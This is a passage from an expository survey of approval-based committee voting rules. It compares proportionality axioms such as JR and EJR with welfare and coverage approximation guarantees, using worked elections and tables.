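This equals the published limit, 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k, exactly when k is a perfect square. The proof also gives the exact guarantee for other committee sizes, because t must be a whole number. For a given t, the bound is smallest when α = t, where it is 1/t + t/k − 1/k. Every JR committee has this ratio in the election with k voters and a bloc of t, so the rule's guarantee is the best possible for a proportional rule at every k. With 80 seats, the worst bloc has nine voters and the guarantee is 0.211.

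For Equal Shares with AV completion, Brill and Peters give a bound of 2/√k − 2/k, or 0.18 with 100 seats. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* corrects a minor error in the proof without changing the result. The argument is similar. As long as every supporter of d has at least 1/p left, the rule can elect d at 1/p per supporter, so it elects only candidates who cost each supporter 1/p or less, and these have at least p approvals. The first supporter of d to fall below 1/p has spent more than (α − 1)/p, so she has paid for more than α − 1 such candidates. This gives only t > α − 1 rather than t ≥ α, which accounts for the extra 1/k in the bound.

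Baychkov obtains the same bound for a version of PAV that can leave seats empty. It subtracts n/k from the PAV score for each member and elects the committee of any size with the highest result, breaking ties in favor of larger committees. The outcome is affordable even though the rule uses no budgets. Removing any member lowers the PAV score by at least n/k, and a supporter who approves x members contributes 1/x to that loss. If supporters split each member's price in proportion to their contributions, this supporter pays at most k/(nx) for each of her x members, and so at most k/n in total. The rule satisfies EJR+, and a variant that adds and removes candidates one at a time runs in polynomial time. In the 24-voter election, the exact rule can elect the same nine candidates as Equal Shares.

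### Why EJR is not enough

The best EJR+ committee can thus collect as many approvals in the worst case as the best JR committee, though the stronger axiom does raise the minimum that a committee satisfying it can collect. Brill and Peters show that for any c between 0 and 1, an affordable committee can satisfy EJR with only order 1/k^(1−c) of AV's welfare, even when it fills all k seats and so leaves none for a completion to improve.

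A version with 100 seats shows how this happens. Each voter approves 50 of 100 popular candidates, and the same number of voters approve each possible set of 50, so half the voters approve any given popular candidate. The voters also form 20 equal groups, and each group approves five further candidates of its own.

Consider the committee made up of these 100 group candidates. Each group has 5% of the voters and a total budget of 5, which covers its five candidates. Every voter approves five members, so the committee could violate EJR only if some set of voters were entitled to six or more seats. Voters who share a group candidate make up at most 5% of the electorate, which is too few. A set of voters could instead share only popular candidates, but such sets shrink quickly as the number of shared candidates rises.

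| Popular candidates shared | Voters who approve all of them | Voters needed for that many seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 24.7% | 2% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 3% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 4% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 5% |

Everyone approves a different selection, so each additional candidate excludes at least half of the remaining voters. By the fifth candidate, too few voters remain to make a claim. The committee therefore satisfies EJR with five approvals per voter, while AV elects the popular candidates, who receive 50 approvals per voter. The ratio is 0.1, below the guarantees of 0.18 for Equal Shares and 0.19 for the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule. GreedyEJR elects this committee because the 20 groups are the only ones with a claim to five seats.

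The general construction has k popular candidates, voters who each approve half of them, and groups with k^c candidates of their own. The committee of group candidates gets k^c approvals per voter and AV's committee gets k/2, so the ratio is 2/k^(1−c). For large k, the group committee satisfies EJR because shared approval of popular candidates doesn't entitle any set of voters to k^c or more seats. Even about log₂ k approved members per voter are enough, since the voters who approve all of any ℓ popular candidates make up at most 1/2^ℓ of the electorate. The ratio can therefore be as low as order (log k)/k.

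EJR+ rules these committees out. In the 100-seat example, half the voters support each unelected popular candidate, so EJR+ would require one of those voters to approve 50 committee members. *Approval-Based Apportionment* (2026) separates the axioms differently, by proving that EJR doesn't imply any constant-factor approximation of EJR+.

Any affordable committee that satisfies EJR+ has a welfare guarantee of order 1/√k after AV completion, whichever rule chose it. If candidate d is unelected and her supporters are ranked from the fewest approved members to the most, EJR+ ensures that the supporter in position m approves at least ⌊mk/n⌋ members. If d has ℓ quotas of supporters, they therefore approve at least (ℓ − 1)/2 members on average. As in the proof for PAV, this makes welfare high if d is very popular. If she is less popular, AV gains less by electing her, and affordability ensures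 that every member has at least n/k approvals. Brill and Peters combine these two cases into a general bound of 1/(4√k) − 1/(2k). This is only 0.02 with 100 seats, so guarantees near the limit depend on the particular rule.

Equal Shares also satisfies a still stronger axiom with no further loss of welfare. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* proves that it meets a strengthened form of EJR+ "up to one" candidate. No rule can always satisfy the exact version, even with two voters and one seat.

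The welfare loss does depend on the axiom when the same voters make a series of decisions. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) finds that the loss differs sharply between JR and its stronger forms, and that requiring JR barely reduces welfare when there are many more rounds than voters.

### Coverage after completion

Affordability alone gives a strong coverage guarantee. An affordable committee with w members costs w in total, and no voter pays more than k/n, so the committee covers at least wn/k voters. If it fills a fraction x = w/k of the seats, it therefore covers at least a fraction x of the electorate.

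Let M be the number of voters whom CC would cover, and v the number whom the affordable committee covers. At least M − v of CC's voters are still uncovered, and CC's k members cover all of them. The best k − w of those members cover at least a fraction 1 − x. After CC completion, coverage is therefore at least

v + (1 − x)(M − v) = (1 − x)M + xv ≥ (1 − x + x²)M.

The last step uses v ≥ xn ≥ xM. The expression 1 − x + x² is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

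Elkind and colleagues first used this argument for GreedyEJR to show that the coverage price of EJR is 4/3. Brill and Peters noticed that the argument requires only affordability, so it also applies to Equal Shares and the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule. EJR already limits coverage to about 3/4 of the maximum, and requiring EJR+ instead does not lower this further.

CC completion is NP-hard because the affordable committee may be empty, and the completion must then solve the whole CC problem. Sequential CC completion is fast and guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. By Feige's theorem, no polynomial-time rule can guarantee more unless P = NP. To prove the guarantee, note that the w members already elected leave a shortfall of at most (1 − w/k)M, which is no more than (1 − 1/k)^w · M, the bound for w greedy choices. Each of the remaining k − w choices multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 −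 1/k, as in the proof for sequential CC.

Another way to fill the seats is to raise everyone's budget until the voters can pay for a full committee, while keeping the condition that no unelected candidate's supporters together have more than 1 left. Sequential Phragmén elects committees of this kind. Brill and Peters prove that all such rules have a coverage guarantee of 1/2 and that no higher constant is possible.

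Adding one voter to the large group in the ten-seat profile where PAV had low coverage illustrates the difference. The large group's 101 voters approve the same ten candidates, and each of the ten groups of ten approves one different candidate. For a small group to buy its candidate, every voter's budget must be at least 0.1, which gives the 101 voters at least 10.1 between them. With nine seats or fewer, they would have more than 1 left and could afford another, so they must take all ten seats, leaving none for the small groups. The committee therefore covers 101 of the 191 voters whom CC can cover, a ratio of 0.53.

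Equal Shares keeps each voter's budget at 10/201. The large group can afford five seats and no small group can afford one, so five seats stay empty. CC completion gives them to five of the small groups, which raises coverage to 151 voters, a ratio of 0.79.

### Welfare and coverage together

These guarantees belong to different completions, and each completion can do badly on the other objective. If no candidate has n/k supporters, any affordable committee is empty, so the completion fills every seat and selects the same committee as AV or CC. The profiles on which AV and CC do badly still apply, because adding enough voters who each approve only a candidate of their own raises n/k above every candidate's support without changing the ratios.

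| Rule | Completion | Welfare, at least | Coverage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Justified Candidate | AV | 2/√k − 1/k | 1/k |
| Equal Shares | AV | 2/√k − 2/k | 1/k |
| Either | CC | 1/k | 3/4 |
| Either | Sequential CC | 1/k | 1 − 1/e |
| Equal Shares | Larger budgets, then AV | 2/√k − 2/k | 1/k |
| Equal Shares | Perturbation | 1/k | 1/2 |

The last two completions come from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. The first, which the Polish city of Wieliczka has used, reruns Equal Shares with larger budgets and stops before it elects too many candidates. This may still leave seats empty. With six voters, two seats and three candidates who each have two supporters of their own, Equal Shares elects nobody at the original budget and all three at the next larger budget, so AV has to fill both seats.

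Perturbation lets other voters help pay for a candidate whose supporters don't have enough money, and elects the candidate who needs the smallest contribution from each of these other voters. Suppose 2,000 voters fill ten seats, 100 of them approve the same ten candidates, and the other 1,900 each approve one candidate whom nobody else approves. Electing the first popular candidate uses up her supporters' money. A candidate whose only supporter still has money then needs slightly less outside help than another popular candidate, so the other nine seats go to candidates with one supporter each. The committee receives 109 approvals in total, compared with 1,000 for AV's committee.

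A completion can do well on both objectives by dividing the empty seats. The 2√k most approved candidates receive at least a fraction 2/√k of AV's welfare, and their share of the committee shrinks as k grows. Elkind and colleagues therefore reserve about 2√k seats for popular candidates and fill the others by first satisfying JR and then maximising coverage. For large committees, this gives nearly 2/√k of the best welfare and nearly 3/4 of the best coverage. Requiring JR alone does not reduce the best possible coverage, so a better method might improve on the 3/4.

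The polynomial-time version chooses greedily instead and guarantees coverage of 1 − e^(−(1 − 2/√k − 1/k)) for k seats. This is 0.55 with 100 seats and 0.62 with 10,000.

Brill and Peters achieve similar results with EJR+, starting from the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule. If the rule fills at least three quarters of the seats, its members cover at least 3/4 of the voters, and AV completion provides the welfare guarantee. If it fills fewer, they add the ⌊2√k⌋ most approved candidates and then use CC completion. The resulting committee guarantees the full 2/√k − 1/k for welfare and at least 3/4 − 2/√k for coverage. With 100 seats, the coverage formula gives 0.55, but directly minimising the expression in the proof gives 0.64.

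A second construction keeps coverage at 3/4 and gives up some welfare. For any number c above 2, its welfare guarantee is the smaller of 2/√(ck) − 2/k and (c − 2)²/(4c²) − 1/k. With 100 seats, the best c is about 4.7, and the welfare guarantee is 0.07 instead of 0.19. With 10,000 seats, the guarantee is 0.012, compared with a limit of 0.020. As k grows, c can be set closer to 2, and the guarantee approaches 1/√2 (about 71%) of the limit.

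## What do ratios show that yes-or-no axioms do not, and the reverse?

An axiom only separates rules that always satisfy it from rules that violate it on at least one profile, so a single counterexample is enough for a rule to fail. An approximation guarantee measures how far a rule can fall short in the worst case. The two methods can therefore rank the same rules very differently.

### Characterising a rule by its properties

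A set of axioms can single out one rule. Lackner and Skowron consider rules that rank all possible committees and impose four conditions:

- **Symmetry:** the names of voters and candidates make no difference.
- **Consistency:** if two separate electorates both prefer one committee to another, so does the combined electorate.
- **Weak efficiency:** replacing a member with a candidate nobody approves never improves a committee.
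- **Continuity:** if a group prefers one committee to another, enough copies of that group can outvote any other group.

They prove that the only rules to meet all four are those that score a committee by how many candidates each voter approves and how many of those are on the committee. A further condition about party-list profiles singles out AV, CC or PAV, as the first section described.

For PAV, that condition is agreement with the D'Hondt method, which determines the weights. Suppose eleven voters fill ten seats. Four approve one party's candidates, six approve another's, and the last voter approves a single candidate. D'Hondt compares parties by their voters per seat, counting the seat in question. The first party's fourth seat, the second party's sixth and the last voter's only seat all have one voter per seat. Only two of these three seats can be filled, and D'Hondt allows any two,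 so the three outcomes must have equal scores. A fourth approved member for four voters must then add as much in total as a first approved member for one voter, so the fourth is worth a quarter of the first for each voter. The same reasoning with other party sizes gives the x-th approved member a weight of 1/x, which is PAV's weight.

*Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules* (Lackner, 2021) obtains similar results for other rules, including SLAV. Ratios don't identify rules in this way. For example, CC, Monroe's rule and leximin Phragmén all have a utilitarian guarantee of 1/k but can elect different committees.

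### A test case: Pareto efficiency

One committee dominates another if it gives some voter more approved members and no voter fewer. A committee is Pareto optimal if no other committee dominates it. A rule is strongly Pareto efficient if it never elects a dominated committee, and weakly Pareto efficient if it elects one only in a tie with the committees that dominate it.

Many rules violate this requirement, even though it seems minimal for any rule meant to serve voters well. Lackner and Skowron give an example with 36 voters and three seats.

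| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | c1, c3, c5 |
| 11–19 | c1, c2, c5 |
| 20 | c1, c2 |
| 21–28 | c2, c4 |
| 29–36 | c3, c4 |

Sequential Phragmén first elects c1, whose 20 supporters then carry a load of 0.05 each. The supporters of c4 carry nothing yet, so electing c4 raises the heaviest load only to 0.0625, compared with 0.083 for c2 or c3. Electing c5 to the last seat raises the heaviest load to 0.103, compared with 0.111 for c2 or c3, so the rule elects c1, c4 and c5.

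The committee of c1, c2 and c3 dominates this one. Every voter approves exactly one of c2 and c3, and every voter except voter 20 approves exactly one of c4 and c5. Replacing c4 and c5 with c2 and c3 would therefore give voter 20 a second approved member and leave every other voter's number unchanged, raising the total from 55 approvals to 56.

Several other rules elect the same dominated committee. Sequential PAV does so because c4 and then c5 add the most points after c1. Equal Shares and the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule stop after electing c1 and c4, and AV completion then adds c5.

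Rules that choose all the seats together can also have this problem. In another example from Lackner and Skowron, 24 voters fill two seats. Candidates c3 and c4 have 11 supporters each, with no overlap. Candidate c1 has 20 supporters, and c2 has the other four. Monroe's rule elects c3 and c4 because each can represent almost half of the voters. Leximin Phragmén also elects them, because electing c2 would make its four supporters carry a whole unit of load. But c3 and c4 leave two voters with no approved member, while c1 and c2 would give every voter exactly one.

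One could repair such a rule by replacing its committee with one that dominates it. This would raise welfare, could not reduce coverage, and would preserve EJR, since no voter would have fewer approved members. But the rule could lose other properties. Lackner and Skowron also cite a proof that even checking whether a committee is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, so no fast general method for this repair is likely to exist.

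### How the axiom sorts rules by welfare

The next table compares Pareto efficiency with the utilitarian guarantees from the previous sections.

| Rule | Pareto efficiency | Utilitarian guarantee, 100 seats |
|---|---|---|
| AV | Strong | 1 |
| PAV | Strong | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| CC | Weak | 0.01 |
| Minimax | Weak | 0 |
| Greedy Justified Candidate, AV completion | Fails | 0.19 |
| Equal Shares, AV completion | Fails | 0.18 to 0.19 |
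| Sequential PAV | Fails | 0.086 to 0.19 |
| Sequential Phragmén | Fails | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Monroe, leximin Phragmén | Fails | 0.01 |

Minimax satisfies the axiom but guarantees no welfare, while the rule with the best possible guarantee for a proportional rule fails it. Sequential Phragmén also fails the axiom, even though its guarantee is of order 1/√k and CC satisfies the axiom with a guarantee of only 1/k.

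The reason is that a single voter's loss prevents domination, however many voters gain. Suppose 1,000 voters approve the same 100 candidates and 99 other voters each approve one candidate of their own. With 100 seats, CC elects one popular candidate and the 99 other candidates. Replacing one of those 99 with another popular candidate would give 1,000 voters an extra approved member and take one from a single voter. CC's committee is therefore Pareto optimal, with 1,099 approvals out of a possible 100,000.

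Sequential Phragmén's failure in the 36-voter election is tiny by comparison. AV would collect 57 approvals there, so the rule's utilitarian ratio is 55/57, or 0.96, and its representation ratio is 1. Under the axiom, this loss of one approval counts the same as any other violation. A guarantee measures the size of the loss, but it too depends on the worst profile and doesn't show how often losses occur.

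Lackner and Skowron conclude that no axiom based on Pareto optimality can separate rules with strong welfare guarantees from those with weak ones, and they leave open whether another meaningful axiom could. Requiring a rule's welfare guarantee to be at least a fixed multiple of 1/√k would separate them, but only by setting a threshold on the ratio itself.

### PAV and Phragmén

Approximation guarantees would hardly have settled the argument Thiele and Phragmén had over their rules in the 1890s. PAV, which is Thiele's rule, and sequential Phragmén have the same known upper bound for welfare, and also for coverage, and their lower bounds are of the same order. The axioms separate the two rules clearly. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) argues that PAV aims for a fair distribution of welfare and Phragmén's rule for a fair distribution of power.

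Their example has six voters and 12 seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all approve c1, c2 and c3, and each also approves one candidate that nobody else approves. Voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve three candidates that nobody else approves. Both rules elect c1, c2 and c3 but fill the other nine seats differently.

| Rule | Approved members, voters 1–3 | Approved members, voters 4–6 | Total approvals | PAV score |
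|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | 3 each | 3 each | 18 | 11 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 4 each | 2 each | 18 | 10.75 |

Both committees receive 18 approvals, the most any committee can get, and every voter approves at least one member of each. Both rules therefore have a utilitarian ratio and a representation ratio of 1, even though the committees differ in three of the twelve seats.

PAV's committee distributes approved members more equally among voters. Moving from Phragmén's committee towards PAV's takes an approved member from a voter with four and gives one to a voter with two. The Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics favours such transfers when they leave the total unchanged.

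Phragmén's committee gives each half of the electorate six of the twelve seats. PAV gives voters 1, 2 and 3 only three seats, because they agree on candidates and are therefore easy to satisfy. Two axioms rule out PAV's committee.

The first is priceability, which gives all voters equal budgets. At the usual budget of k/n = 2, voters 4, 5 and 6 can't afford three members each. A budget of 3 would be enough, but voters 1, 2 and 3 would together have six units left after paying for c1, c2 and c3. At least one of them could buy her own candidate with money to spare, which priceability doesn't allow. Larger budgets would leave them with even more.

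The second is laminar proportionality. It applies to profiles that can be broken down by the following steps:

1. If all voters approve the same candidates, any of those candidates may fill the seats.
2. If all voters approve some candidate but otherwise disagree, she gets a seat, and the procedure continues without her.
3. If the electorate splits into two parts that approve no candidate in common, each part fills a share of the seats in proportion to its size. These shares must be whole numbers.

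In the example, step 3 gives six seats to each half. Voters 1, 2 and 3 elect their common candidates under step 2 and then one candidate each. The other three voters elect two each, so the result is Phragmén's committee.

Peters and Skowron prove that no rule can satisfy laminar proportionality if it compares committees only by how many members each voter approves. They construct two elections with eight voters and 20 seats, in which each half of the electorate is entitled to ten seats. In the first election, the voters in each half agree with one another to the same extent, and every voter gets six approved members. In the second, one half has more approved candidates in common, so its ten seats give each of its voters seven approved members, while each voter in the other half gets five. Both sets of approval counts are possible in both elections. A rule based only on these counts must rank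 them the same way each time, so it violates laminar proportionality in one of the elections.

Both outcomes have 48 approvals and cover all eight voters, so neither the welfare ratio nor the coverage ratio distinguishes them.

### What EJR adds

PAV satisfies EJR, but Markus Brill and colleagues showed in 2017 that sequential Phragmén does not. The following election has 24 voters and 12 seats, so the quota is two voters.

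| Number of voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c1 |
| 2 | a, b, c2 |
| 6 | c1 to c12 |
| 5 | c2 to c12 |
| 9 | c3 to c12 |

Four voters approve both a and b. They make up two quotas, so EJR requires at least one of them to have two approved committee members. Sequential Phragmén elects c1 to c12, which gives each of these voters only one. Electing c1 and c2 has already put load on them, so giving a the last seat would raise the heaviest load to 0.558, while electing the last of c3 to c12 raises it only to 0.538.

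This committee is perfect by both ratios because it has 221 approvals, the highest possible number, and covers all 24 voters. Replacing c1 with a would lose four approvals but raise the PAV score by half a point, so PAV wouldn't elect the original committee. EJR protects the four voters' claim to a second member even when satisfying it reduces total approvals.

Priceability offers no such protection. Suppose 100 voters fill 100 seats, and each approves one personal candidate and the same 100 common candidates. The committee of personal candidates is priceable, since each voter can pay for her own, but it receives only 100 approvals in total, while the committee of common candidates would receive 10,000. EJR rules out the first committee because the voters as a group are entitled to 100 seats and agree on 100 candidates.

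A rule can combine these protections. Equal Shares satisfies both EJR and laminar proportionality, no matter which method fills the seats it leaves empty. It also remains priceable if Phragmén's method fills those seats using the voters' leftover budgets.

### Who loses, and who can manipulate the result

Phragmén published an objection to Thiele's rule in 1899. In Peters and Skowron's version of his example, 3,000 voters approve a and four candidates from party B, while 1,000 approve a and four candidates from party C. With five seats to fill, PAV elects a and all four B candidates, for a PAV score of 7,850. Sequential Phragmén elects a, three B candidates and one C candidate, for a PAV score of 7,750.

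PAV's committee has 16,000 approvals, as many as AV's, while Phragmén's has 14,000. The utilitarian ratio is therefore 1 for PAV and 0.875 for Phragmén's rule, and both have a representation ratio of 1. PAV does better on these ratios, but its committee leaves a quarter of the voters without a member from their own party. EJR allows this because those voters approve a, who is on the committee. Laminar proportionality doesn't, because it requires electing a and then dividing the other four seats three to one. Phragmén called PAV's behaviour "a very serious flaw" because it discourages parties from agreeing on a common candidate.

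It also gives voters a reason to hide their approval of one. Suppose 3,001 voters approve a and the B candidates, 800 approve a and the C candidates, and 200 approve only the C candidates. PAV again elects a and the four B candidates, by a margin of 0.2 points. If one of the 800 voters leaves a off her ballot, PAV instead elects a, three B candidates and one C candidate. She then has two members she truly approves of instead of one. Total welfare, measured by the voters' true approvals, falls from 15,805 to 13,804.

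An approximation guarantee doesn't show whether voters can gain by misreporting their approvals, because it compares committees using the submitted ballots, whether or not those ballots are honest. The axiom of strategyproofness requires that no voter can gain this way. Of the rules in Lackner and Skowron's overview, only AV is known to satisfy it, and AV does so only if voters have no preferences among the candidates they approve.

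No proportional rule can do the same in general. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, considers committees of at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and numbers of voters divisible by k. He proves that no rule electing a single committee can satisfy strategyproofness together with two weak requirements:

- A candidate whom nobody approves gets a seat only if there are too few approved candidates to fill the committee.
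- On a party-list profile, a candidate gets a seat if at least n/k voters approve her and nobody else.

A computer search found the proof, which Peters then simplified by hand.

In *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) prove a similar impossibility for elections in which voters approve whole parties. They then weaken strategyproofness so that it applies only to voters who approve none of the elected parties. Most common rules still fail this weaker axiom, but it helps to characterise CC among Thiele's rules. CC thus has an advantage that its utilitarian guarantee of 1/k doesn't reflect.

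### When the number of seats changes

Committee monotonicity requires that adding a seat never removes anyone already elected. This matters when, for example, a group buys the k items it voted for and then finds money for one more.

PAV and CC both violate committee monotonicity. In an election with ten voters and three candidates, suppose voters 1–5 approve d, voters 6–10 approve e, and voters 3–8 approve f. With one seat, both rules elect f, who has six approvals. With two seats, both elect d and e, who together have the approval of every voter, so f loses her seat because the committee grew. Under PAV, d and e score 10 points, while f and either of the others score 9.5. Sequential PAV would keep f.

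Each value of an approximation guarantee comes from comparing only committees of the same size, so the guarantee does not restrict how a rule's two-member committee relates to its one-member committee.

Candidate monotonicity, a related axiom, requires that a candidate never lose her seat because she gained approvals. Monroe's rule violates it, and so does Equal Shares, even though Equal Shares has a strong welfare guarantee. Lackner and Skowron regard a violation as a serious argument against a rule when candidates are people who deserve fair treatment, but not when they are objects.

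### Is the choice of AV and CC arbitrary?

A low ratio is a fault only if the reference rule's objective is worth pursuing, so the choice of reference is a value judgement. Lackner and Skowron acknowledge that their criteria offer only one point of view. They defend them partly on the grounds that axioms characterise AV and CC as the rules for individual excellence and diversity, respectively. The case for the ratios therefore depends partly on the axiomatic method and its assumptions, including consistency, which Monroe's rule, both Phragmén rules and Equal Shares all violate.

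They also considered a more egalitarian reference, which maximises the number of approved members for the voter with the fewest. Suppose 999 voters approve the same 20 candidates, one voter approves ten others, and there are ten seats. Splitting the seats equally would give every voter five approved members. AV, PAV and Monroe's rule give the lone voter none, so their ratio is zero. Minimax and sequential CC do better here but reach zero on other profiles. Among the rules they study, only CC has a guarantee above zero, so this measure is nearly useless for comparing them. They regard coverage as a partial substitute, because it counts the voters with at least one approved member.

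The other objection is to the assumption, mentioned in the first section, that a voter values each approved member equally. If voters gained nothing from approved members beyond the first, CC would maximise the sum of utilities, and its low utilitarian guarantee would result from measuring the wrong thing. Lackner and Skowron reply that they hold each voter's utility fixed and treat AV and CC as different ways of combining utilities. This lets them compare all rules in the same units, but approval ballots can't show whether the assumption is true. For hospital sites, for example, coverage may be the better measure of welfare.

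A ratio depends on what counts as zero utility as well as on how committees are ranked, so assumptions that lead to the same ranking can produce very different ratios. If a voter also gains one unit of utility for every candidate she doesn't approve who stays off the committee, AV still maximises the total for a fixed committee size. But CC's ratio changes. In the three-seat profile from the first section, where ten voters approve the same three candidates and three others each approve one candidate, it rises from 12/30, or 0.4, to 30/66, or 0.45. If 100 candidates whom nobody approves also stand, it rises to 1,330/1,366, or 0.97.

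Pareto efficiency needs the weaker assumption that a voter's utility rises with each additional approved member, however slightly. A dominated committee is worse under every utility function that meets this assumption. But if only the first approved member counts, the committee that sequential Phragmén elects in the 36-voter example is no longer dominated, because voter 20 gains nothing from a second approved member.

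## Can proportionality itself be expressed as a number?

There are two main ways to measure proportionality. One is to use PAV as a third reference rule, alongside AV and CC, and divide a committee's PAV score by the highest PAV score possible on the same ballots. The other is to start from an axiom such as EJR and calculate how much representation a rule guarantees to the groups the axiom protects.

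### Shares of the best PAV score

Suppose 90 voters approve the candidates of party A, ten approve those of party B, and there are ten seats. PAV elects nine A candidates and one B candidate, for a score of 90 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) + 10, or about 264.6. A committee of ten A candidates scores about 263.6, which is 99.6% of the maximum. But it violates JR, because party B's ten voters make up a full quota and have no representative.

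The two committees differ in only one seat. Party A's tenth seat adds 90/10 = 9 points and party B's first adds 10, so excluding B lowers the score by 1 point out of 264.6. The loss is even smaller in larger committees. If there are 100 seats, 99 voters approve A and one approves B, excluding B lowers the score by 0.01 points out of 513.56, so the committee without B still gets 99.998% of the maximum score.

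A proportional committee can have a much lower ratio. In the 30/20/5 election from the first section, CC's committee satisfies EJR, but its ratio is only 0.85.

Fast algorithms can't guarantee PAV ratios near 99%. The greedy argument for sequential CC also applies to the PAV score, so sequential PAV reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%. In 2020, Dudycz, Manurangsi, Marcinkowski and Sornat found a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees about 79.7% and proved that no such algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. Neither percentage is high enough to imply JR.

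### Why local search still satisfies EJR

Local search keeps swapping committee members while a swap can raise the PAV score by some minimum amount. It guarantees EJR even though it may not find the highest score. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives a short version of the argument.

Let x(i) be the number of committee members whom voter i approves. Adding an unelected candidate c raises the PAV score by the sum of 1/(x(i) + 1) over the supporters of c. The committee now has k + 1 members, and one of them has to leave. The costs of removing each member separately add up to at most n, because each voter contributes at most 1 to this total. Some member's removal therefore costs at most n/(k + 1). If adding c gained n/k or more, the whole swap would gain at least

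n/k − n/(k + 1) = n/(k(k + 1)).

Once no swap gains this much, every unelected candidate c must satisfy

sum of 1/(x(i) + 1) over the supporters of c < n/k.

EJR+ follows because if ℓn/k supporters of c each approved at most ℓ − 1 members, each would contribute at least 1/ℓ to the sum, which would then reach n/k.

In the 90/10 election, the minimum gain is 100/110, or about 0.91 points. Replacing an A candidate with a B candidate gains 1 point, so local search makes the swap. With ten seats, local search needs at most 322 swaps, however many voters there are, because the PAV score can't exceed n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10). Without a minimum gain, it can take more than polynomially many swaps, as in an example Becker and colleagues cite.

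The same threshold shows how high a PAV ratio must be to imply proportionality. A committee satisfies EJR+ if its PAV score is less than n/(k(k + 1)) below the maximum. With ten seats, a ratio of 99.69% guarantees this, while the committee that violated JR had a ratio of 99.62%. The PAV ratio is therefore a poor scale for comparing committees, and the gain from the best single swap is more informative.

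### The proportionality degree

Skowron (2018), in *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules*, measures how well a rule represents groups of voters who agree. The measure is the average number of committee members that a group's voters approve. EJR requires only that one voter in a group entitled to ℓ seats, and agreeing on at least ℓ candidates, approve at least ℓ members. Suppose 400 voters are entitled to four seats and agree on at least four candidates. A committee violates EJR if each of them approves exactly three members, while another committee can satisfy EJR even though the group's average is only about 1.5.

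A rule has the proportionality guarantee g(ℓ, k) if, in every election with n voters and k seats, every group of at least ℓn/k voters who share at least g(ℓ, k) approved candidates approves, on average per voter, at least g(ℓ, k) committee members. The proportionality degree is the best such guarantee, usually stated as a function of ℓ that holds for every committee size.

No rule can achieve the ideal degree of ℓ. In the first section's example, four overlapping groups of voters in a ring each have their own candidate, and there are three seats. Two of the four voters in the losing candidate's group approve one committee member each, so the group's average is 1/2. With k seats and k + 1 groups, the average is 2/(k + 1), which approaches zero as k grows. No rule can therefore guarantee a fixed positive average to every group of one quota at all committee sizes. Skowron cites a proof that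 no rule can have a degree above ℓ − 1 in general.

PAV achieves ℓ − 1. Take a group of at least ℓn/k voters who share at least ℓ − 1 candidates. If all the shared candidates have seats, the average is at least ℓ − 1. Otherwise the voters share an unelected candidate, and by the inequality above, their values of 1/(x(i) + 1) add up to less than n/k. The inequality between harmonic and arithmetic means then implies that the average of x(i) + 1 is greater than

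(ℓn/k) ÷ (n/k) = ℓ,

so the average of x(i) is greater than ℓ − 1. Local search has the same guarantee, since the proof uses nothing else about PAV.

Skowron describes sequential Phragmén in terms of money. Each voter earns one credit per unit of time, and a candidate costs n credits. As soon as a candidate's supporters have n credits between them, they buy her and spend everything they have. Filling k seats takes at least k units of time.

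A group of ℓn/k voters who share an unelected candidate never holds more than n credits, so its average balance is at most k/ℓ. After k units of time, these voters have spent an average of at least k − k/ℓ each. If each payment were k/ℓ, they would approve at least ℓ − 1 committee members on average, as under PAV. Payments can be larger, however, because the voters who pay may be the ones with the highest balances. By tracking how unequal the balances become, Skowron proves that the average payment is at most 2k/ℓ, which gives a degree of at least (ℓ − 1)/2. A family of bad profiles shows that the degree is at most ℓ/2.

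Sequential PAV's guarantee depends on D, the number of points the last elected candidate adds. No unelected candidate can add more than D, so the same calculation gives a group an average of at least ℓ(n/k)/D − 1.

Under sequential PAV, D can exceed n/k. Suppose eight voters fill three seats. Two approve a and b, two approve a and c, two approve only b, and two approve only c. All three candidates have four supporters, so the rule may elect a first. It then elects b and c, each of which adds 3 points, while n/k is 2.67. With D = 3, the guarantee is 0.889ℓ − 1.

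Skowron used linear programming to search for the largest possible D and found that this is the worst case for three seats. The factor is 0.78 for ten seats and at least 0.69 for 200. Finding a formula for all committee sizes remained an open problem.

Skowron also compares sequential PAV with sequential Phragmén for a group of one quota when there are ten seats, and says that sequential PAV guarantees at least 0.78 approved members. That figure leaves out the −1, and the ring example shows that no rule can guarantee more than 2/11 in this case. The comparison does hold for larger groups. With 200 seats and a group entitled to ten, sequential PAV guarantees an average of at least 5.9 approved members, and sequential Phragmén at most 5.2.

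| Rule | Proportionality degree | Group entitled to 10 seats | Order of utilitarian guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | ℓ − 1 | 9 | 1/√k |
| Sequential PAV, up to 200 seats | at least about 0.7ℓ − 1 | about 6 | 1/√k |
| Sequential Phragmén | (ℓ − 1)/2 to ℓ/2 | 4.5 to 5 | 1/√k |
| Any rule with EJR | at least (ℓ − 1)/2 | at least 4.5 | none from EJR alone |
| CC, Monroe, leximin Phragmén | at most 1 | at most 1 | 1/k |

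The bound for EJR comes from applying the axiom repeatedly. Some voter in the group approves at least ℓ committee members. Without her, the group is still large enough for ℓ − 1 seats, so another voter approves at least ℓ − 1, and so on.

The last row follows from the election with 1,000 voters and 100 common candidates in the fourth section. There, 900 voters agree on all the common candidates and are entitled to 90 seats, but these three rules give each of them only one approved member.

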